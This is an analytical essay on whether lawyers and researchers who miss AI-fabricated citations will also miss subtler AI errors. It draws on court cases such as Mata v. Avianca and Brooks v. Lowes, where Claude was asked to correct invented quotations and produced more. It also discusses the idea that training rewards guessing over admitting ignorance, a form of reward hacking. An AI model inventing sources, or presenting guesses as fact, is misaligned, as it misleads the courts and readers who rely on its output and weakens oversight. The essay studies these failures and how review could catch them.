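# Whether missed AI citation errors predict failure to catch harder AI mistakes

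## Fabricated citations and how they are checked

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, article or other source that does not exist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce these references in the same format as real ones, and people copy them into documents that others rely on. The best-known examples come from courtrooms, but scientists publish them too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a Columbia University review of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computer science. The review found a fake reference in one of every 435 papers from the first three months of 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023.

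These errors are very easy to find, since anyone can type a case citation into a free search page and see whether the case is there. Some observers therefore infer that people who let such errors through will also let through the harder mistakes of more capable AI systems. If they are right, that is bad news for oversight, the arrangements by which people check an AI system's output and stop or correct it when it is wrong. But a fake citation in a court filing does not by itself show whether a person never looked for the error or looked and did not recognise it.

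### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent case began in 2022, when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to answer that an airline's bankruptcy pauses, or "tolls", the limit, and he needed cases to support that argument.

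In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what Schwartz had done, using his testimony and saved chat. The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first asked for an argument that bankruptcy tolls the time limit, and the output contained no case law. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz quoted them in his brief without having the full text of any. He was not admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief after reading it for flow and grammar but without opening any of the authorities it cited. They filed it on 1 March 2023.

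Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate seven of the decisions. The court could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April he filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. On 22 June Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, based largely on what the lawyers did after the original filing. He wrote that if they had admitted the truth in March or April, the record "now would look quite different".

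Schwartz testified that he knew of free sites for finding a decision by its citation, and that he searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but could not find it. Castel noted that it was unclear from the testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before the April one. Schwartz supposed that the case was unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up." This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. The testimony is only fair evidence of it, though, because a lawyer facing sanctions would rather look credulous than dishonest. Castel called a similar claim in Schwartz's written declaration, made two days before the hearing, "highly dubious".

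### How a model comes to produce a fake case

ChatGPT's citation for that case was "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which refers to a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, printed in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, at page 1339. Every published federal appeals decision has a citation in this format, so a model trained on legal text learns the format well. It is harder to learn which numbers belong to which case, because nothing in the name Varghese indicates volume 925 or page 1339.

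*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in general terms why this difference produces "hallucinations", the field's word for plausible false output. In the first stage of training, developers fit a model to a huge body of text. The paper links writing true statements to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that wrote only true statements would therefore be a good sorter. But no model can reliably sort arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, unless they appeared in the training text often enough to be learned. The model must therefore also make errors when it writes, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in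 the training text, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape this bound, but it would fit the text poorly.

Case citations and bibliographic details seem to merit the same treatment as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

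Later training removes many of these errors. But most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will answer even when it doesn't know. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can have the same effect, because it penalises admissions of ignorance. It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge and how much from these rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines this question by comparing versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training.

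Few fake citations are entirely made up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted faulty academic references from a range of models and found that only 6% were outright fabrications, while 31% were near misses of real publications and most of the rest were even closer to real ones. The *Mata* papers contain a similar example. ChatGPT cited "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, and its citation is 516 U.S. 217, so ChatGPT got only the names and the volume number right.

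The rate of fabricated citations has fallen a good deal. *Hierarchical Memorization* cites an earlier finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. By late 2026 the newest models almost never invented an academic source, according to an analysis that UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays from *Nature*. However, the analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and many people still use older models. Even legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

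### Two checks on one citation

*Zicherman* illustrates both of the checks that matter here. An existence check is looking up whether a cited source is real. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project, describes Citation Lookup, a free page on the website CourtListener where users can look up American cases. The user enters a citation, follows the page to the case at that citation, and checks its name, which should take less than a minute. For a long brief, a developer can submit all the citations at once to a companion service, which compares them with more than 18 million citations in CourtListener and flags those it cannot match.

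*Zicherman* is not at 516 F.3d 1237. Castel found that the page falls within *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which starts two pages earlier. An empty result would have been harder to interpret, since a real case may be missing from a free database or the writer may have mistyped a digit. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools for finding invented citations, found typing errors like this in genuine briefs, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Schwartz's theory that the case was unpublished could never have explained *Varghese*, because its citation was to a page in a published volume, and another case occupies that page too.

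A search by name finds the real *Zicherman*. The second check, a support check, is reading a cited source to see whether it says what the writer cites it for. The Supreme Court held in *Zicherman* that the Warsaw Convention, an earlier air-travel treaty, does not allow damages for the loss of a dead relative's companionship. The opinion does not discuss the effect of bankruptcy, so it was no use to Mata. To find this out, a checker has to know what point the brief cites the opinion for and then read it, which may take a few minutes for a marked passage or an hour or more for a long decision. Hicks names only "a careful read of the cited case" for this check, and no software.

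A citation can point to a real case and still fail the support check. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited *In re Rimstat* by its correct name, volume and page as a case about bankruptcy, but the real *Rimstat* is about punishing lawyers for misconduct. Anyone who opened the case would notice, but some mismatches are much subtler. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) treats checking support as a separate task from spotting fabrications, and its hardest test items cite the real case but change the page number within it. To catch the error, a reviewer has to compare the cited page with the sentence in the brief.

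### Who is supposed to check

The drafter is the first person who could run these checks, but the signer has the formal duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents a paper to a federal court certifies a belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it. The duty also binds people without lawyers, and it lasts as long as the signer keeps defending the paper. A firm ordinarily shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

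Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law under Rule 11. He also wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and he cited precedent that a merely incorrect statement of law does not violate the rule. The rule does not prescribe particular checks, so the judge decides what counts as a reasonable inquiry. Some newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library quotes one state's requirement that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

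The opponent and the court don't certify the other side's brief, but the opponent has every reason to look for weaknesses in it and the judge has to rule on it. In *Mata*, they caught the fabricated citations that the drafter and the signer had let through. But courts are not a dependable final check. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a Mississippi federal court, drafted by a law clerk with an AI tool, that cited a non-existent appeals decision. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the case away from that judge.

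### Charlotin's database

Most published counts of such cases rely on the work of Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who began collecting them in April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the page listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Robert (2026) reported the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. *Mata* is not the earliest entry, because an appeal court in Western Australia had remarked on fictitious authorities six weeks before.

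Charlotin's list counts decisions, so *Mata* appears once, although its entry records ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the AI use, which he describes as a judgement call. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, and he does not try to cover every fake citation. The list also omits fakes that a lawyer found and deleted before filing and fakes that nobody has noticed yet, so it cannot be used to calculate rates of fabrication or checking. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

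By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries (59%) concern people representing themselves and 587 (39%) concern lawyers, with a handful concerning experts, judges and others. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries.

The errors also go beyond fake cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the firm LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors: 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether the cited cases exist could therefore have missed nearly half of the errors courts recorded.

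Robert reports 462, 435 and 376 decisions for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI tools for most of the decline, but some of it may come from delays in adding decisions to the database. Subtracting the four figures from the database's total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of about 712 on 29 December 2025. If the quarterly counts go by date of decision, Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions after 2025 ended, and the counts for recent quarters will grow too.

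### Subtle errors

A subtle error is a mistake that a simple lookup can't expose and that takes expert reading or reasoning to find. Hicks gives a legal example from a test of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded a point the client didn't need to give up. The cases in such a brief are real and the prose reads like ordinary legal writing, so a reader can recognize the mistake only by knowing the client's position and what the other side could have proved without the concession.

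Suppose an AI system analyses a trial of a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. It compares patients who took the drug with those who did not and adjusts for differences in their blood pressure, which is often sensible, but it uses readings taken after treatment began. The adjustment removes the effect the trial was meant to measure, and the drug appears to do nothing. The references are all genuine and the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by noticing when the readings were taken and working out why that matters.

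## The inference from easy errors to hard ones, premise by premise

Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay on a European Commission discussion site, makes the boldest version of this inference. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States, had filed a document with AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. The essay concludes that if lawyers of that standing could not see through confident AI output, then "no review process built on human cognition can". LawFuel's *Sullivan & Cromwell Joins the AI Hall of Shame* similarly asks what hope there is for everyone else.

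Others draw a narrower conclusion. Thomas Dietterich chairs the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In May 2026 he announced one-year bans for authors who post AI output they plainly did not check, with made-up references as one example. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes him as writing that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". The Sixth Circuit appeals court reasoned similarly in March 2026, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). After finding more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in two lawyers' briefs, the judges wrote that they could no longer rely on what those lawyers told them and would have to verify everything themselves.

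Dietterich and the judges generalize from one error to other statements by the same people. They need to claim only that people who skipped one check cannot vouch for the rest, not that the other statements are false. The Futurium author generalizes from one firm to every human reviewer, and from invented cases to all other AI errors. Butterick, a lawyer and writer, generalizes about as broadly in *Layers of lawyers and liars*. He starts from Charlotin's database and ends with what he calls a "zero-agency catastrophe", a disaster that people bring about by trusting language models as they would trust each other, without any AI system having goals of its own.

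None of these writers spells out the steps in between, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument. A charitable version runs:

1. Professionals miss fabricated citations.
2. Fabricated citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch.
3. Whoever misses an easier error will miss a harder one.
4. The people who oversee more capable AI systems will resemble these professionals.
5. So oversight will fail on harder errors.

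### What "miss" and "easiest" mean

Premise 1 is true of some professionals. Courts have recorded hundreds of filings in which lawyers missed fake citations, and referees at scientific conferences miss them too. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses an analysis of the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The analysis found at least 53 accepted papers with a hallucinated reference, although the organisers had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Fortune (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found 50 fake citations in papers under review for another conference, ICLR. Neither count includes the fakes that referees noticed, so neither shows what share they missed.

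The word "miss" also covers both skipped and failed reviews. A review is skipped if no one carried out the check that would have exposed the error, and failed if someone carried out a relevant check and still didn't catch it. Premise 1 is true in either case, but what follows from it depends heavily on which one happened.

Premise 2 also needs a qualification, because a fake citation is very easy to catch for a person who checks whether the source exists and close to impossible for a person who doesn't. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, an article for trial lawyers, calls the wholly invented case the easiest hallucination to catch "with verification tools", and adds that it is apparently not easy enough. The tools matter because someone who only reads the document has nothing to notice. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that fake academic references look just like real ones.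 A mistake in a proof, by contrast, is visible on the page to any reader who can follow it.

Some fake citations can survive a quick search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 17 references that combined a real title with the wrong authors, venue or year. A search for the title would bring up a genuine paper, and a hurried checker might stop there. The audit also found that many references that first looked suspicious were database mismatches or ordinary human errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fake citations from NeurIPS papers, reports that a plausible title, a working link and familiar author names can together get a fake past a superficial check. To catch such fakes, a checker has to confirm that every detail belongs to the same real source.

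These complications don't overturn premise 2. Comparing a title, a list of authors and a year with a publisher's record is tedious, but it takes no judgement about the science. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) looked for fake references that had survived peer review at leading conferences. They note that it is difficult to use technical statements to assess how much unsupported AI text reaches the published record. That difficulty is a good reason to expect subtler errors to get through unnoticed too, but it also means hardly anyone can count them.

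### Checking and detecting

Premise 3 sounds like common sense. A person who can't lift ten kilos can't lift twenty. But catching an error takes two steps, since someone has to examine it and then has to recognise it as an error, and a person may do badly at one step and well at the other. The two steps give a simple formula:

catch rate = checking rate × detection rate

The checking rate is the share of errors of a given kind that reviewers examine with a suitable check. The detection rate is the share of those that reviewers recognise as errors. The catch rate is the share of all errors of that kind that reviewers find.

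Suppose reviewers check whether the cited source exists for 70% of the fabricated citations in a set of documents, and recognise 99% of the fakes they check. They catch 0.70 × 0.99, or 69.3%, of the fakes. If they examine subtle errors just as often but recognise only 40% of the ones they examine, they catch 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%. When reviewers check both kinds of error equally often, premise 3 holds as a claim about rates, because they catch a smaller share of the harder errors.

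Reviewers with the same abilities might check different things. Suppose they regard references as a formality and check only 20% of the fakes, so they catch 0.20 × 0.99, or 19.8%. Their employer has told them to rework every analysis from scratch, so they examine all of the subtle errors and catch 40%. These reviewers catch the harder errors about twice as often as the easy ones, even though they miss about four out of five fake citations.

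All of these figures are invented, and the 40% in particular stands in for something that researchers have to measure. The general condition does not depend on them. Reviewers catch harder errors less often than easier ones unless checking rises by a larger factor than detection falls. Write *c* for the checking rate and *d* for the detection rate. Reviewers catch the harder error more often only when

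*c*(hard) / *c*(easy) > *d*(easy) / *d*(hard)

In the example, detection falls by a factor of about 2.5, from 99% to 40%, and checking rises by a factor of 5, from 20% to 100%. The two catch rates would be equal if reviewers checked 49.5% of the subtle errors. If reviewers already check more than about 40% of the fakes, they will catch a smaller share of the subtle errors than of the fakes, even if they check every one. A reversal of this kind is therefore possible only where people check citations fairly rarely.

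The formula also shows a tension between premises 2 and 3. The inference to harder errors works only if fake citations are easy to recognise, but the easier they are to recognise, the weaker the evidence a miss provides about anyone's ability to recognise errors. In the first example, the reviewers miss 30.7% of the fakes. Of those 30.7 percentage points, 30 are fakes that no one checked and 0.7 are fakes that someone checked but failed to recognise. Skipped reviews therefore account for about 98% of the misses, and this share grows as errors become easier to recognise.

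That leaves the checking rate. The inference might still hold if people who skip one check tend to skip the others, and Jessica argues along these lines. She writes that authors who use a language model for their references and leave no time to check the result either don't understand the errors such models make or don't make getting the facts right a priority. She thinks machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know about those errors. On her view, a fake reference is a sign of a general attitude, which would lower every checking rate.

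Some evidence suggests that checking depends on the material as well as the person. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for related tasks. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify summaries but had no significant effect on the maths problems, where verification stayed low. Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and some blamed the time limit. So the two checking rates can differ, as a reversal requires, but the result doesn't suggest that people save their checking for the errors that are hardest to see.

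The rates can also rise and fall together, because people often check something when it looks wrong to them. In Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026), a law professor describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about a point of law. Claude's answer contradicted the professor's view and cited five cases. The professor recognised two of them and was fairly sure they did not support the answer. After reading all five, the professor found the answer completely wrong. A reader who knew none of the cases would have had less reason to open them. When an AI system works beyond its overseers' expertise, they may be worse at recognising errors and also less likely to suspect there are any.

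### When one check includes another

For citations, the link between the easy error and the harder one is stronger. Checking whether a source supports a claim means reading it, and nobody can read a source that does not exist. In *Gregoire v. San Francisco Bay Area Rapid Transit District* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an earlier judge's statement that "an attorney who submits fake cases clearly has not read those nonexistent cases." It also cited an appeals court's statement that lawyers must read their authorities and "thereby confirm" that they exist. A law firm leader quoted in Above the Law's *Elite Biglaw Firm Learns The Real Cost Of AI Hallucinations* (2026) worries about fake citations because a judge who finds one knows that the firm didn't read the case.

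Anyone who checks whether a source supports a claim has to find the source first, so a missed fake proves that no one did a proper support check on that citation either. If people run support checks only on sources they have opened, and unsupported and invented citations turn up in the same sorts of places, then unsupported citations can't be checked at a higher rate than invented ones. Their detection rate is also lower, because a mismatch between a case and a sentence is harder to recognise than an empty search result. Premise 3 is therefore true under these conditions.

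The briefs in the Sixth Circuit case fit this pattern. They cited invented cases and included a quotation that does not appear in the opinion they credited. They also cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the claim that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods, although the main opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected. A lawyer who opened each source could have found all of these errors. But the court did not establish that anyone had used AI, and both lawyers had been in trouble for dishonesty before, so their briefs are weak evidence about how ordinary professionals work.

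Missing one fake citation does not prove that a lawyer failed to check the others. In *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), from the same California district court, a lawyer said that he had downloaded the published cases in his brief and run them through a service that tracks later rulings. The judge took this as an admission that he had made no effort to review the unpublished cases, and the fakes were cited as unpublished cases. If his account is accurate, he might have caught a misdescribed published case while missing an invented unpublished one.

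The number of surviving fakes also matters. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a law firm described a process in which a supervising attorney "spot-checks" the authorities in each brief. Suppose a spot check covers a random fifth of the citations and recognises every fake it covers. A single fake will still get through 80% of the time. Ten fakes will all get through only about 11% of the time, and finding any one of them should prompt the supervisor to check the rest. Ten surviving fakes in a long brief are therefore much stronger evidence that nobody checked the citations than a single fake, which is compatible with regular spot checks.

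A real citation also doesn't show that anyone read the source. *GhostCite* cites an estimate, from before language models were widely used, that authors copied a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without consulting the originals. Readers had no easy way to tell because those references were real, but fabricated citations have helped make the habit visible.

A lawyer can also skip the reading and still be right about the law. EDRM's *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition* (2026) describes a lawyer who at first defended her fake cases by saying that her legal propositions were correct. Courts reasonably reject this excuse, because Rule 11 requires an inquiry even when the propositions turn out to be correct. But the excuse shows that a fake citation is evidence of how someone worked, and only indirectly of whether the rest of the document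 is wrong.

Outside citations, the harder check often doesn't include the easier one. A referee can test a proof line by line without looking up any references, unless the proof depends on a result from one of them. Similarly, a reviewer of the drug trial described earlier can find the subtle but fatal mistake in the analysis by asking when the staff took the blood-pressure readings. If that reviewer never opens the bibliography, they will miss the easier error of an invented paper listed there.

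The NeurIPS board relied on a gap of this kind when it said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. Jessica describes an even more innocent case, in which a friend gave a model a list of full, correct citations just before a deadline and asked it only to fix the formatting. The output contained one extra paper that did not exist. The friend's failure to recheck the references after that last edit is weak evidence of how carefully the friend had checked the research. One reader of the post suggested that many authors think of citations as a formality and are happy to delegate them. Jessica replies to all such excuses that references are part of a paper's evidence, and that authors who accidentally invented experimental results would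 get no sympathy. That seems right as a standard for what authors owe their readers, but it doesn't predict which other errors they will miss.

### A blank answer and a wrong answer

Suppose the first question on a maths exam is simple addition and the tenth is a difficult proof. A student who attempts the addition and gets it wrong has shown a lack of ability, so the teacher can fairly expect the proof to go badly too. Leaving the addition blank is much weaker evidence of inability, because the student may have run out of time, thought the question was worth too few marks, or not turned the page.

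A failed review is like a wrong answer on a test, and a skipped review is like a blank. Both score zero, so they look the same to a judge who finds a fake case in a brief. The Futurium author treats the Sullivan & Cromwell filing as a wrong answer, in which skilled readers did their best and still missed the errors. But in its apology, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026), the firm said it had not properly reviewed the citations, which sounds more like a blank.

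Blank answers still help predict future results. A teacher whose student leaves half of every paper blank should expect more blanks next time, and the student will fail however talented they are. In the same way, an overseer who never examines an AI system's work will catch none of its errors. But extra time, or a rule that every question needs an answer, might help the student who leaves blanks, while it would do very little for one who can't add.

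### From these professionals to future overseers

Premise 4 extends the argument from today's courtrooms and conferences to the people who will supervise more capable systems. It's not obvious which of today's professionals those people will resemble. In *Mata*, one side's lawyers filed invented cases, and the other side's lawyers looked them up and could not find them. Schwartz was checking his own brief and wanted his cases to be real, while Avianca's lawyers were paid to find weaknesses in it. An overseer whose only job is to look for mistakes might behave more like Avianca's lawyers, while one who has to approve a lot of AI output before a deadline might behave more like Schwartz. Even Butterick, who is pessimistic, expects highly diligent people to keep working on Supreme Court briefs, and the worst AI text to accumulate in the courts that handle evictions and family disputes.

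The conclusion that "oversight will fail" is also ambiguous. It might mean that reviewers catch harder errors less often, or that they catch almost none. The argument supports at most the first reading, unless someone adds figures for how often reviewers check and how many errors they recognise. A catch rate of 28% would be alarming for a system that could cause a disaster with one mistake. It might be tolerable where errors are easy to reverse, or where several people review the same work. Two reviewers who each caught 28% independently would together catch about 48%. In practice they would probably do worse, because both are likely to skip the same things.

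Three objections to the argument challenge different premises. The first is that the known cases reflect a selection effect, because only careless users come to public attention and they are not typical. On this view, premise 1 is true of the people in the records but not of professionals in general, and premise 4 is weaker if future overseers come from the more careful majority. The second objection is that the people in these cases didn't check the citations at all. This challenges premise 3, because people who never looked for an easy error have not shown that they would fail to recognise a hard one. The third objection, to premise 4, is that people would put in more effort where the stakes are higher. If so, future overseers will check much more often than the lawyers in Charlotin's database, though they will not necessarily be better at recognising the errors they examine.

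## Whether review failed or never took place

Judges' descriptions of these cases often support the second objection, that nobody checked the citations. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), the court could not establish where a fake citation came from, but it found a "failure to check or even try to read the cited law". If most cases are like that one, missed citation errors are evidence about how often lawyers check, and only very weak evidence about what they can detect.

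A researcher can test the objection by asking, for each error that reached a court, which check would have exposed it and whether anyone did that check. The main difficulty is that most of the information about a firm's review comes from lawyers who are trying to avoid punishment.

### Briefs that nobody checked

The clearest example is *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in the federal court in Manhattan. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who represented one of the defendants, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla questioned him under oath and later set out his method. Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then put his work through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, checked citations with a product called Paxton AI, and then ran the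 brief through AI again. He answered "Correct, I did not" when Failla put it to him that he had not fully checked the citations before filing.

No person opened a case in any of the three rounds of review. Feldman had already told another defendant's lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations", Westlaw being one of the two main paid databases of American law. He also knew that he could use both databases at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) describes another lawyer who had Claude draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", and the motion contained phantom quotations.

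Feldman suggested that the AI checks had introduced the false citations. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the citations and that Feldman had never verified them. She added that even by his own account, he had cited cases without reading them. She entered judgment against his client. According to National Law Review (2026), she ordered Feldman in October 2026 to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the fakes.

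A Louisiana case, *Brooks v. Lowes*, is more informative because someone did check an earlier draft. The plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, had Claude write a brief. According to Judge Jerry Edwards's order of 18 May 2026, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a law clerk reviewed the draft and found that Claude had made up quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the second version without reviewing it. That version also contained invented quotations. Edwards fined him $1,000 and found it hard to understand how a lawyer who knew the risks could have trusted Claude so blindly. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Wilkins had believed the corrected output was accurate.

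The errors in that brief were harder to catch than an invented case. Edwards (2026) went through them one by one in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, an order from the month before. Every case he named was real, so these citations would all have passed a check that the cases exist. One quotation had "policy" where the opinion has "purpose". Another had "tortfeasor", the legal word for someone who commits a civil wrong, where the opinion has "defendant". Other quotations appeared nowhere in the opinions that the brief credited.

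Yet the clerk had found errors of this kind in the first draft. The office could detect invented quotations, and it missed the later ones because nobody looked for them. We can't calculate the clerk's detection rate without a count of all the errors in the first draft. A check covers only the version the checker saw, and asking an AI system to fix a document produces a new version. Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026) reports that Lowe's accused Wilkins's whole firm of an "unchecked habit" of misquoting the law. If this allegation by an opponent is true, the second draft was not an isolated lapse.

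Some lawyers also skip review when they put their names on other people's work. Lawyers from elsewhere often file through local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court. The Straits Times quotes a Mississippi judge who fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp" in that role. In a Delaware case (Keckley, 2026), local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

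Senior lawyers can also fail to check AI output. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a former federal prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, had drafted a brief with an AI tool and failed to verify it. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided.

### Reviewers who checked something else

In other cases, several people reviewed a document carefully but for the wrong things. In January 2025 a jury ordered the Chicago Housing Authority to pay $24 million over two children's exposure to lead paint. Its law firm, Goldberg Segalla, asked the court to undo the verdict and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case ChatGPT had invented, as an Illinois Supreme Court decision on the main disputed question of evidence. According to Above the Law, which quotes the *Chicago Tribune*, three other lawyers at the firm and the client's in-house counsel reviewed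 the motion before the firm filed it.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) records what two of the lawyers said about that review. Danielle Malaty, the partner who had used ChatGPT, did not check its cases and knew that other partners would go over her work. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, gave the motion what he called a "final look-through" for typing errors and mistakes about what had happened at the trial. He said he did not expect himself to "cite check over 58 cases". He relied on a colleague from the firm's appeals group for the law and planned to read the cases when he prepared for the hearing. As far as either of them knew, nobody at the firm had discussed *Mack* before the other side reported that it did not exist.

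This counts as skipped review because nobody seems to have looked up *Mack*. Unlike in Feldman's case, though, Mason did examine the document. His kind of reading could have caught a misnamed witness but not a fake precedent. Malaty and Mason each treated the citations as somebody else's job, so adding reviewers did not add a citation check. To know how well its documents are protected, a firm would have to ask what each reader looks for, because the number of readers alone is close to useless.

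Mason insisted three times that the problem was a single case. The plaintiffs then found fourteen citations in the motion to cases that did not support the claims made, and the firm agreed to withdraw six of them. In one, the motion claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut in a jury's award, when the court had refused to order one. The judge noted that these were not nuanced differences of interpretation, so anyone who had read the opinions should have noticed the errors.

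The firm blamed AI for only two errors across its filings, *Mack* and one other invented case. If that is right, people made the remaining mistakes and the same review let those through too, so the gap in review was older than the firm's use of ChatGPT.

Mason also said he had no reason to suspect a fake because the firm prohibited AI. But the firm's chief operating officer said the ban applied only to use without prior approval and had ended on 12 March 2025, five days before the firm filed the motion. Under the policy that replaced it, lawyers were supposed to review AI output meticulously. Staff filed the firm's papers from a template that already contained Mason's electronic signature, so signing did not require him to look at anything. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports penalties of $50,000 for the firm and $10,000 for one lawyer.

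### What Sullivan & Cromwell left unexplained

The Sullivan & Cromwell filing, on which the Futurium essay relied, could be a case of failed review. In a letter of 18 April 2026 to the bankruptcy judge Martin Glenn, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described two safeguards. The first was its AI policy, which requires lawyers to complete two training modules before using the tools. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Someone had not followed this policy. The second was the firm's general review of legal citations, whether or not AI had produced them. The firm wrote that "this review process did not identify" the AI errors. The review also missed other errors that seemed to come at least partly from manual mistakes.

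Read literally, that describes a citation check that took place and missed the errors. This would count against the objection, because the checkers would have been trained staff at a leading firm who were looking for this sort of problem. But the firm mentioned the review straight after its "general policies and training requirements", so the phrase may refer to a written procedure that nobody properly carried out on this motion. The firm did not say who reviewed the motion, whether they opened the sources, or whether they knew that a colleague had used AI.

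It also did not say how many errors the reviewers had found and corrected before filing. In a schedule attached to the letter, the firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion, including page numbers, dates and quotations. If the reviewers had already removed 40 errors, their review would have been real but poor, but if they had removed none, it would be hard to believe that they had opened the sources at all. The firm did not mark which errors came from AI either. A conscientious reader can miss a wrong page number but should catch an invented quotation when comparing it with the opinion.

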